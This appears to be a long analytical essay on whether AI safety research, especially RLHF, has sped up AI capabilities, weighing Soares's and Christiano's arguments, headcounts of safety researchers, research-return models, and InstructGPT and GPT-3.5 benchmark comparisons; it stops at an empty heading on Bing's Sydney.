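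The post does give reasons, drawn from the history of science, despite Christiano's complaint about missing evidence. Soares thought it hard to produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless someone retreats for several years to rethink the basic concepts. He also thought technical fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation knows the subject well enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a large workforce cannot finish it in five years.

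These examples are hand-picked, and none concerns AI. One commenter observed that they all come from mathematics or theory, which may be the most sequential work people do, while engineering often speeds up greatly in wartime. Another defended the choice, arguing that nobody yet knows what aligning an AGI would involve even in principle, and that once someone has invented a framework, a great many engineers could help apply it. The two mainly disagreed about whether alignment needs a new theory or can proceed by testing and improving existing methods. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* assumes Soares's claim for the sake of discussion and explores how researchers could still divide such work. Several people can try different ideas at the same time, which improves the chance that one succeeds, but the successful idea may still take its full 25 years.

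Soares's argument also depends on capabilities research being easier to divide than alignment research. One commenter asked whether he had a similar model for building AGI. If capabilities research also has long sequential steps, only progress on those steps brings AGI closer, and safety researchers who help with the divisible part do little harm. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives this some support, proposing that technological progress in general depends on people's ability to divide, coordinate and combine their work, so that beyond some point extra research effort adds little.

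If capabilities research does divide easily, Soares's argument counts against a large share, because thousands of people can then push AI forward at once and a safety researcher's accidental contribution adds little to their work. The contribution could be large only if the safety researcher found something the others were missing, which is Barnes's argument again.

Soares accepted some projects that might help capabilities. He granted that the work of studying how existing systems behave is easy to divide among many people. He also favoured more theoretical work on the nature of agents and their goals, despite some risk of capability advances, provided researchers did not publish any large advances. He thought unusual research was less likely than mainstream research to speed AI up, but likely to speed it up more if it did. With mainstream research, someone else would probably have the same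 idea a few months or years later.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues for a stricter policy based on a similar concern about deadlines. In Conjecture's view, alignment must be solved before the first AI system capable of killing everyone is built, so anyone who wants to advance capabilities for alignment's sake should have an overwhelming case. A plausible case is too easy to find, because capability work brings money and prestige, and any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement. Conjecture said in the comments that it was most concerned about deliberate acceleration, though also about side effects, so the policy is only indirectly relevant to the incidental share.

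Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, said these incentives did not match his experience. He described pressure from his peers to work on safety and stay away from capabilities. If most safety researchers feel the same pressure, their relative yield should be lower than that of a field that ignores side effects.

### A more recent argument from competition

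*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* reaches a pessimistic conclusion through a different argument. It argues that if researchers show that AI companies need more safeguards, and no government enforces them, cautious companies will adopt the safeguards and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The reckless companies' better models then attract more investment and help build their successors, which widens the lead. As an example of caution hurting a company, it cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products.

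In this scenario safety research makes catastrophe more likely without adding anything to capabilities. The author even assumes that safeguards slow down whoever adopts them, but thinks this may be the argument's weakest premise. Habryka, by contrast, thought RLHF had helped OpenAI sell its model. Both effects are possible, depending on the kind of safety work. Training a chatbot to avoid offensive remarks makes it easier to sell, whereas months of testing before release delay it. An estimate of the total therefore has to subtract the delays from the gains.

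### The factual questions in dispute

The two sides part on these questions:

- How many people do safety research, and are they different enough from other AI researchers for a headcount to mislead?
- How much does AI progress depend on new ideas, and how much on chips and money? If chips and money do most of the work, even very insightful people can add only a little.
- Did RLHF enable models to do more, or did it mainly make them easier to use and sell?
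- How soon would companies with no particular concern about catastrophe have fixed the same faults?
- Has other safety research, such as the study of what happens inside a model, given capabilities researchers ideas that they actually use?
- When an AI product succeeds earlier, how much of the extra investment goes into more capable systems, and how much sooner do those systems arrive?
- Does alignment include steps that more people cannot shorten, and does capabilities research include fewer of them? This affects how much harm a given speed-up does, even if the share is small.

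## How many safety researchers there are and what extra researchers add

### Counting the field

Christiano guessed that safety staff equal 1 to 10 per cent of the AI field. Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the safety field twice, which helps check that guess. In 2022 he estimated about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500. The technical figure matters more here because policy and advocacy work is unlikely to make models more capable by accident.

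McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini's Deep Research tool. He looked at each one's staff pages and publications and guessed how many people worked full-time on safety. His technical list has 70 organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. He also fitted a curve in which technical FTEs grow by 21 per cent a year, which would bring the total to about 730 by autumn 2026.

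A commenter from CHAI objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, which left out academics who do similar work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. The list gave CHAI 10 FTEs, when 18 would have been closer. Other readers were surprised by how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Another commenter noticed that the second count had also raised the figures for earlier years. The figure for 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, he is probably still missing a third to a half of them. McAleese attributed part of the change to his new model, which gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers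 in 2010. This makes the early figures too high and the growth rate too low.

Other errors make the count too high. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, and some of the non-technical institutes spend only part of their time on advanced AI. A range of 600 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025 allows for most of these errors.

### What to compare the count with

The share depends at least as much on the comparison group. An older essay on how much academics contribute to safety gives a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. McAleese's 600 would be less than 1 per cent of that number. But most of those academics have little to do with the most capable models, which come from a handful of companies.

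Good figures for the companies' research staff are hard to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list a breakdown of staff by role among the data they would like AI companies to publish. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, many of them not researchers. If the leading developers together employed 3,000 capabilities researchers, which is only a guess, the whole technical safety field would be 20 per cent as large. But only about 90 of the people on McAleese's list work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, which would be 3 per cent of the number of capabilities researchers.

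Publications are another measure, but counting them also requires a definition of safety research. *How we define AI safety tools*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that there are no widely accepted standards for what belongs in the field. ETO therefore wrote its own very broad definition and trained a model to find matching articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 per cent of AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, so safety's share of citations would be about 3.5 per cent. Citations are a poor measure of capability gains, but they suggest that other researchers read this work.

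*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers a more selective set, the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 4.2 per cent as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Most of the recent safety papers come from outside the dedicated safety field. The project could analyse 954 of them for 2026, and only 150 had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links.

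| Safety research counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 technical FTEs, 2025 | 84,000 to 103,000 academic AI researchers | 0.6–0.7% |
| 1,200 technical FTEs, allowing for undercounting | The same academics | 1.2–1.4% |
| Articles under ETO's broad definition, 2018–2023 | All AI articles | 2% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2026 | All accepted papers | 8.3% |
| Conference papers linked to a safety organisation or funder, 2026 | All accepted papers | 1.3% |
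| 90 technical FTEs at leading developers | 3,000 capabilities researchers there (a guess) | 3% |
| All 600 technical FTEs | The same 3,000 | 20% |

All but the last of these figures fall within Christiano's range or below it. The last is above it, but treats every safety researcher as if they worked on frontier models. The 8.3 per cent is near the top of the range, but many of the authors it covers are ordinary machine-learning researchers who took up a safety topic. Their by-products belong in the total only if their main purpose was to reduce harm, which a title and abstract may not reveal.

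The definition also affects which gains count. Alignment training, the category closest to RLHF, accounted for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers and 0.8 per cent of all papers the conferences accepted. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounted for 657. Papers in these two areas are more likely to help capabilities than, say, the 26 on policy and governance.

The companies' own publications probably exaggerate safety's share of their research, though they seem a more direct measure. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke classified the titles of 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. A commenter replied that laboratories rarely publish work that would help a competitor build a better language model, but many still publish safety work. Another pointed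 out that Finke's program had not searched the separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts.

Safety's share of conference papers has risen quickly, but its share of staff at leading developers may have fallen. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at these companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, whereas McAleese's curve for safety staff grows by about a fifth a year. If both trends describe the same companies, any share calculated from today's staff understates safety's share in the years when RLHF was new and OpenAI was much smaller.

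### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, which separates crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In slightly different letters it is

$$\dot{E} = L^{\lambda} E^{1-\beta}$$

$E$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. $\dot{E}$ is how fast $E$ improves, and $L$ is the amount of research labour.

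The exponent $\lambda$, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter", reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1, there is no duplication and doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.5, the same doubling makes progress only 41 per cent faster.

The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If $\beta$ is positive, a field needs ever more research effort to keep improving at a constant percentage rate. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern. Christiano's third premise, diminishing returns to simultaneous effort, is about $\lambda$. His argument does not use $\beta$, but $\beta$ affects how long an incidental gain lasts.

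Cunningham and colleagues estimate the long-run return to research, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of ideas, so the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort (staff and computing power for experiments combined) to be tripling each year, which gives a long-run return of about 1.

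This figure is rough because it assumes steady growth and because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI agents. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.3 implied by Christiano's guess, which is the immediate change in the speed of all AI progress when only the number of people rises. A long-run return of 1 means that a permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent better than they would otherwise have been.

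### How far people can replace chips

An extra researcher adds little if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. They add more if good judgement can replace experiments, for example by identifying the few worth running. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible from companies' spending. Over the past decade, computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If chips can do some of the work of people, companies should have bought a lot more computing power per employee as a result.

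The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that computing power per employee rises by 2.58 per cent when salaries rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. On this estimate, people and computing power can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced a company's raw computing power in their model with the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford. They did this because an experiment large enough to be informative about GPT-2 may be too small to reveal much about a model a thousand times larger. Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at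 which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too rough to show which of the two versions is right. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the salaries are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The coarsest assumption is that every company's research computing equalled a third of its training computing in every year. In the second version, this assumption fixes in advance the number of frontier experiments each company could run, which was supposed to vary. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio would not affect the result if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill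 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

If experiments are the main constraint on AI progress, a capability idea that a safety researcher comes across has to compete with everyone else's ideas for a test. A safety team inside a laboratory also uses chips for its own experiments, which may displace capability experiments. That would reduce the team's net contribution to capabilities and could even make it negative.

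### Christiano's value of 0.3

None of these papers estimates the number Christiano guessed at, but combining their figures gives a rough estimate. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the cost shows how much that input adds at the margin. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. So 1 per cent more researchers would increase research effort by about a third of 1 per cent, and $\lambda$ reduces the effect further if teams duplicate each other's work.

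Better algorithms are only part of AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training computing grows four- to fivefold, algorithms supply about 42 per cent of the growth, measured in logarithms so that a doubling counts the same from either source. Multiplying the three factors gives the returns to extra researchers:

$$r = \lambda \times (\text{researchers' share of research effort}) \times 0.42$$

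| | Salaries are a third of research effort | Researchers are the only input |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicated effort ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Heavy duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Christiano's 0.31 is near the top of this range. It fits best if computing power limits research less than its cost suggests and teams rarely duplicate each other's work. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, would raise every figure by nearly half.

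If safety staff equal 10 per cent of the field and have Christiano's relative yield of 10 per cent, returns between 0.07 and 0.42 give a speed-up of 0.07 to 0.4 per cent, compared with the earlier figure of 0.3 per cent. If their relative yield is tenfold, the speed-up is 5 to 34 per cent, compared with the earlier 24 per cent. Uncertainty about returns therefore changes the answer by a factor of about six, while disagreement over relative yield changes it by a factor of a hundred or more.

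If ideas get harder to find, a group that speeds up research reaches the harder ones sooner, so its lead over a world without it eventually stops growing. Suppose safety researchers permanently add as much to capabilities as 10 per cent more capabilities staff would. If salaries make up a third of research effort and the long-run return is 1, algorithms would end up about 3.2 per cent better. Because algorithms and computing power together multiply effective training by about 13.5 each year, this lead amounts to four or five days in total. The earlier calculation for the same case gave 11 days for every year of work.

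That result is much stronger than Christiano claimed, and probably too strong. By the same arithmetic, permanently doubling the number of AI researchers would bring any given capability forward by only about a month. Companies that compete so hard for researchers seem to expect more than that. If people are the only input to research, that estimate rises to about three months. AI Impacts' preliminary look at past technologies is also evidence against the idea that leads fade. But if ideas in AI are getting even slightly harder to find, adding up each year's speed-up overstates the total.

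### How much comes from algorithms, and from how many ideas

The 42 per cent above depends on recent growth rates, and other periods and methods give different estimates. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while computing power grew by a factor of about ten million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 38 per cent of the combined growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Its estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The tenfold annual figure, which includes post-training, would put algorithms' share at about 60 per cent.

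An ordinary average over researchers would still be useful if thousands of people had each contributed a small part of this progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they had in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The components' gains also overlapped, so a modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

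Small improvements explained very little of the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with computing power, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending this trend to the largest models of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together these two innovations made up 88 per cent of the gains that the team could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

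The reconstruction extrapolates a long way, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. It also finds a total gain of 3,360 times, while the earlier estimate was 6.5 times as large. Better data or many small innovations could account for that gap, which would make progress look less concentrated. But the two innovations still accounted for most of the reconstructed gains when the team varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 per cent in either direction.

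Neither innovation came from safety research. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. If the reconstruction is right, safety research contributed at most the remaining 12 per cent of these gains, and only if it produced every smaller improvement. This supports Christiano's view on pre-training up to 2023.

This is much weaker evidence about RLHF, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of pre-training. They note that instruction tuning and constitutional AI, a way of training a model on written principles, make models more useful without making pre-training more efficient. Their study also did not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Estimates that cover post-training differ on how much it matters. One puts progress across all of training at 3.5-fold a year, barely above the threefold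 estimate for pre-training alone. The tenfold estimate allows for another threefold gain each year from everything after pre-training, which is where alignment researchers have done much of their work.

Computing power and algorithms are also hard to separate. The Transformer's advantage grew because developers kept building larger models, so part of the 352-fold gain depended on the money they spent on chips. Any single percentage for algorithms' share of progress also depends on the starting point chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues find that recent models have gained about 63 per cent a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against LSTMs. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a twofold advantage that does not grow from year to year.

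Because much of the progress came from a few innovations, a group's headcount is a weak guide to what it contributed. If one researcher in fifty works on safety, and every researcher is equally likely to make each of the two big innovations, safety researchers would on average supply 2 per cent of the gains from them. But there is a 96 per cent chance that they would make neither, and a small chance that they would make the Transformer, which alone accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gains. Their actual share could therefore be far from 2 per cent, even if that was a reasonable expectation beforehand.

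*How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds about nine safety papers from 2019 at the conferences it covers, 0.3 per cent of the total. That year, Ziegler and colleagues first applied RLHF to GPT-2. Someone estimating safety research's effect on AI products from that percentage would have expected almost none. The field's size in 2019 is no reason to think that RLHF added a lot to capability, but it is also little evidence that it didn't.

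### Research agents

By 2026, AI agents were doing part of the research alongside people, writing much of the code at leading developers and running some experiments. Anthropic surveyed its researchers for the documentation of its Claude Mythos Preview model, and they reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also says that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

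These figures probably overstate the change in research. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because an agent can write ten lines where one would do. OpenAI did not give the share of computing itself, so the 100-fold rise could have started from almost nothing. On research tasks, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

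AI agents are unlikely to help all researchers equally, so safety's share of research effort could change even if its share of researchers does not. Suppose safety researchers are 2 per cent of the field, and agents double their output but quadruple that of capabilities researchers. Safety's share of total effort would fall to about 1 per cent. It could also rise if a developer gave its safety team an unusually large amount of computing power for agents. Safety's share of research spending, including spending on chips, would reflect these changes better than its share of researchers, but developers do not publish that figure.

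One forecast expects agents to speed up capabilities research before safety research. Its author scored five areas of each on how easily AI could accelerate them, and capabilities averaged 6.5 out of 10 against 5.2 for safety. Capabilities scored higher mainly because an agent can easily tell whether a change made training cheaper but not whether a theory of alignment is correct. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings from three chatbots, so they are only suggestive. One commenter doubted that capabilities research would speed up first, arguing that once agents can do week-long tasks well, capabilities researchers will need long and expensive tests to see any improvement, while many safety experiments will still work with short tasks.

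Agents also create a loop in which better AI improves the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues study this loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Even if Anthropic's fourfold gain is accurate, it works out at about 9 per cent a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the inputs are very uncertain and that the gain per point is probably rising.

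Below that threshold, faster progress still depends on companies hiring more people and buying more chips. But as agents do more of the research, a safety researcher who makes agents more reliable also speeds up the capabilities researchers who use them. Christiano guessed a relative yield of 10 per cent when people did nearly all the research, and that may be too low for this kind of work.

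## What RLHF added to AI systems

If any safety research is an exception to Christiano's expectation of small gains, it is probably RLHF. How large an exception depends on what RLHF added to the models trained with it. In its 2022 InstructGPT experiment, OpenAI compared the same language model at successive stages of training, which helps show what RLHF added.

### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, first with supervised learning and then with RLHF. In the main test, contractors judged the models' answers to requests from OpenAI customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of training.

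The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85 per cent of the comparisons. GPT-3 did better when its prompt opened with a few examples of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. After two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening, InstructGPT won 71 per cent of the comparisons against GPT-3 with the opening they chose.

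Contractors liked ordinary GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a special opening prompt, then the supervised fine-tuned model, and they liked the RLHF models best. They preferred InstructGPT to the full-sized supervised model about 73 per cent of the time. This is the experiment's closest measure of the effect of RLHF alone, because both models had the same pre-training. But InstructGPT had also learned from human rankings, while the supervised model had only the demonstrations, so the gap might have been smaller if OpenAI had spent the same money on more demonstrations.

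The kind of demonstration mattered too. The team fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The FLAN copy won 30 per cent of comparisons against the model trained on OpenAI's own demonstrations, and the T0 copy won 27 per cent. Changing the kind of supervised data therefore affected people's preferences about as much as adding RLHF did.

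This extra training took little computing power. The supervised model used 0.13 per cent as much as the pre-training of GPT-3, and InstructGPT used 1.6 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. Critics of RLHF could reasonably cite that conclusion, since it comes from the alignment team itself, but it concerns how much customers liked the answers.

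### Why a preferred answer need not mean a more capable model

A preference rate measures how often people choose one answer over another, but not how much better they think it is. If InstructGPT's answers contained the same information as GPT-3's but were always slightly better organised, InstructGPT could win nearly every comparison without being able to do anything new.

GPT-3 often lost to InstructGPT because it did not treat the prompt as a request. In one example, the researchers asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story prompts in the same style, while InstructGPT wrote the story. In another, they asked what a list in a piece of code was for. GPT-3 replied with multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. GPT-3 answered the code question in about half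 of its attempts, however, so it already had some of the ability. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* similarly describes pre-training as the stage that usually builds knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities, and instruction tuning as the stage that teaches a model to answer in a question-and-answer format.

Benchmarks with fixed answers test capability better than preferences do, and InstructGPT's results on them were mixed. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column is the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, which was still trained to predict ordinary text during RLHF so that it would lose less of what it had learned. Higher scores are better, but the rows use different scales.

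| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Judging whether a text supports a claim (RTE) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
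| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation, a decline the team called an alignment tax. Including ordinary text in the training recovered part of it. When the prompt included a few worked examples, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within a few points on DROP and translation, so some of the decline probably came from the form of its answers. A chatty reply scores lower when it is compared word by word with a short correct answer.

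OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-4 in 2023, using the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The model averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after. These questions test knowledge and some reasoning, which RLHF barely improved, but they don't test long answers or projects.

TruthfulQA is the main exception in the table. Its questions tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and a good score requires answers that are both true and informative. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed GPT-3's score, while RLHF tripled it. The gain was smaller under a prompt that told the models to give no answer unless completely certain. The RLHF model's score then fell to 38 per cent, against 23 for GPT-3 and 26 for the supervised model. When working from a given text, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, in 21 per cent of cases instead of 41.

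RLHF training contains few new facts, so it probably made the model's answers more truthful by teaching it to use knowledge it had absorbed in pre-training. If that counts as capability, RLHF produced a real gain that supervised fine-tuning on the same project did not.

### Gains measured in computing power

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare with each other or with the gains from larger models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement has a gain of 5 if a model without it would need five times as much computing power in training to do as well as a model with it.

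One estimate used OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT to compare the gains from fine-tuning with those from larger models. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so the computing power used rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On preference ratings, supervised fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in size, and RLHF helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the computing power for training.

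This number is very fragile. A footnote in the paper gives 520 instead, the product of 4 and 130. Davidson and colleagues also called the preference measure overly optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. A 3,900-fold gain in general capability would also be hard to believe. Algorithms and computing power were together multiplying effective training by about 13.5 a year, so such a gain would have put InstructGPT about three years ahead of GPT-3 in everything, including the translation and reading tests on which it did worse.

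On TruthfulQA and two summarising tests, Davidson and colleagues put the gain as equivalent to over 130 times the computing power, because the smallest InstructGPT outscored the largest GPT-3. But larger versions of GPT-3 were hardly better at these tasks than small ones. In OpenAI's results, going from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters raised GPT-3's TruthfulQA score only from 19 to 25 per cent, and its summarising score from 0.182 to 0.196. When size helps this little, any method that helps at all will seem equivalent to an enormous increase in computing power, a problem Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The two summarising tests may also not be separate evidence, since OpenAI's table lists the same twelve scores for both, which looks like a copying error.

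Many other language benchmarks showed no gain. The combined gain from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF therefore ranges from nothing to several thousandfold, depending on the test. The largest gains come from tests of what people like or from tests on which larger models did little better than smaller ones.

Other post-training methods had smaller reported gains but improved problem-solving more. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine helped more than a 20-fold increase would have on tests of facts and arithmetic. These figures have many of the same weaknesses, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. But they are a reason to doubt that RLHF improved capability unusually much, even compared with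 other low-compute methods of the same period.

### What made ChatGPT different

In his reply to Christiano in January 2023, Habryka wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave other reasons. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations with ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try, whereas it had offered earlier models mainly to developers. The public had also missed most of the progress since GPT-3 and now saw more than two years of it at once. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

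Habryka's claim was wrong about the models. ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3, and Christiano pointed to significant capability gains between the two. This correction doesn't rule out a narrower version of the claim, that GPT-3.5 might have failed as a public chatbot without RLHF. Habryka thought training on written dialogues would have been a poor substitute for RLHF.

Christiano was willing to bet that OpenAI had written such dialogues anyway, and it had. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The company used these for supervised fine-tuning before it applied RLHF, so ChatGPT's success is evidence for the combination and cannot show how well the dialogues would have worked alone.

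Christiano conceded that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF. Another commenter guessed that the two methods differ little in how often they produce good answers but more in how often they avoid bad ones. This would help Habryka's case, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. The InstructGPT experiment mostly compared typical answers, so it can't show whether the guess is right.

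### Two versions of GPT-3.5

The closest thing to a test of what RLHF added to GPT-3.5 is a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold to developers. It released text-davinci-002 in early 2022 and text-davinci-003 on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT. Many people assumed that OpenAI had used RLHF on both. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company then published a description of its models which showed that it had used RLHF only on text-davinci-003. The update therefore withdrew an earlier post's claim that RLHF had caused the repetitive and oddly confident answers of text-davinci-002. People were still arguing in February 2025 about who was to blame for the confusion. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accuses the company of deception, while a reply says that OpenAI never explicitly equated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RLHF but made it easy for anyone who did not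 read its documentation carefully to confuse them.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven. The model had therefore already learned from human feedback, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 can at best show what those two steps added, which is less than the full value of human feedback.

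Christiano described the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as real but modest. Scale, a company that supplies data for AI training, measured it in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* by asking both models to classify 250 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four labelled examples, text-davinci-002 got 91.6 per cent right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2 per cent, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30 per cent more accurate than the older model, and did about as well as the older model had with examples.

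In this test, the newer model's advantage was that the user didn't have to write four examples. That helps someone who types a question and expects an answer much more than it helps a developer who knows how to write a prompt. The InstructGPT results were similar, in that a good opening to the prompt closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

The best evidence of a new ability in Scale's report is poetry. Text-davinci-003 could write rhyming verse on request and made a fair attempt at iambic pentameter, while text-davinci-002 mostly failed to rhyme and ignored the metre. Scale gave a few examples but no success rates. The newer model's summaries were also about 65 per cent longer, and when Scale asked for one sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model. Scale usually found the extra detail helpful, but raters who like detail may prefer a longer answer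 even if the model is no more capable. Scale also had an interest in a good result, because it had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for text-davinci-003.

RLHF may not have caused any of these differences. OpenAI said that models trained by the same method might have used different data, and that it generally used the best data available at the time. Text-davinci-003 could have had newer pre-training data or an extra training stage. Users' impressions don't settle the question either. One person who worked with OpenAI's models most days found that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002, and was less sure about its successor. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in informal Turing tests, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it was released. A third noticed that ChatGPT kept track of long conversations better, but this may only mean that it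 could take in more text at a time.

If these confounds all favoured the newer model, RLHF's effect was smaller than the modest difference Christiano saw. But some could have favoured the older model, and RLHF may have improved reliability more than measurements on Yelp reviews showed.

### Bing's Sydney

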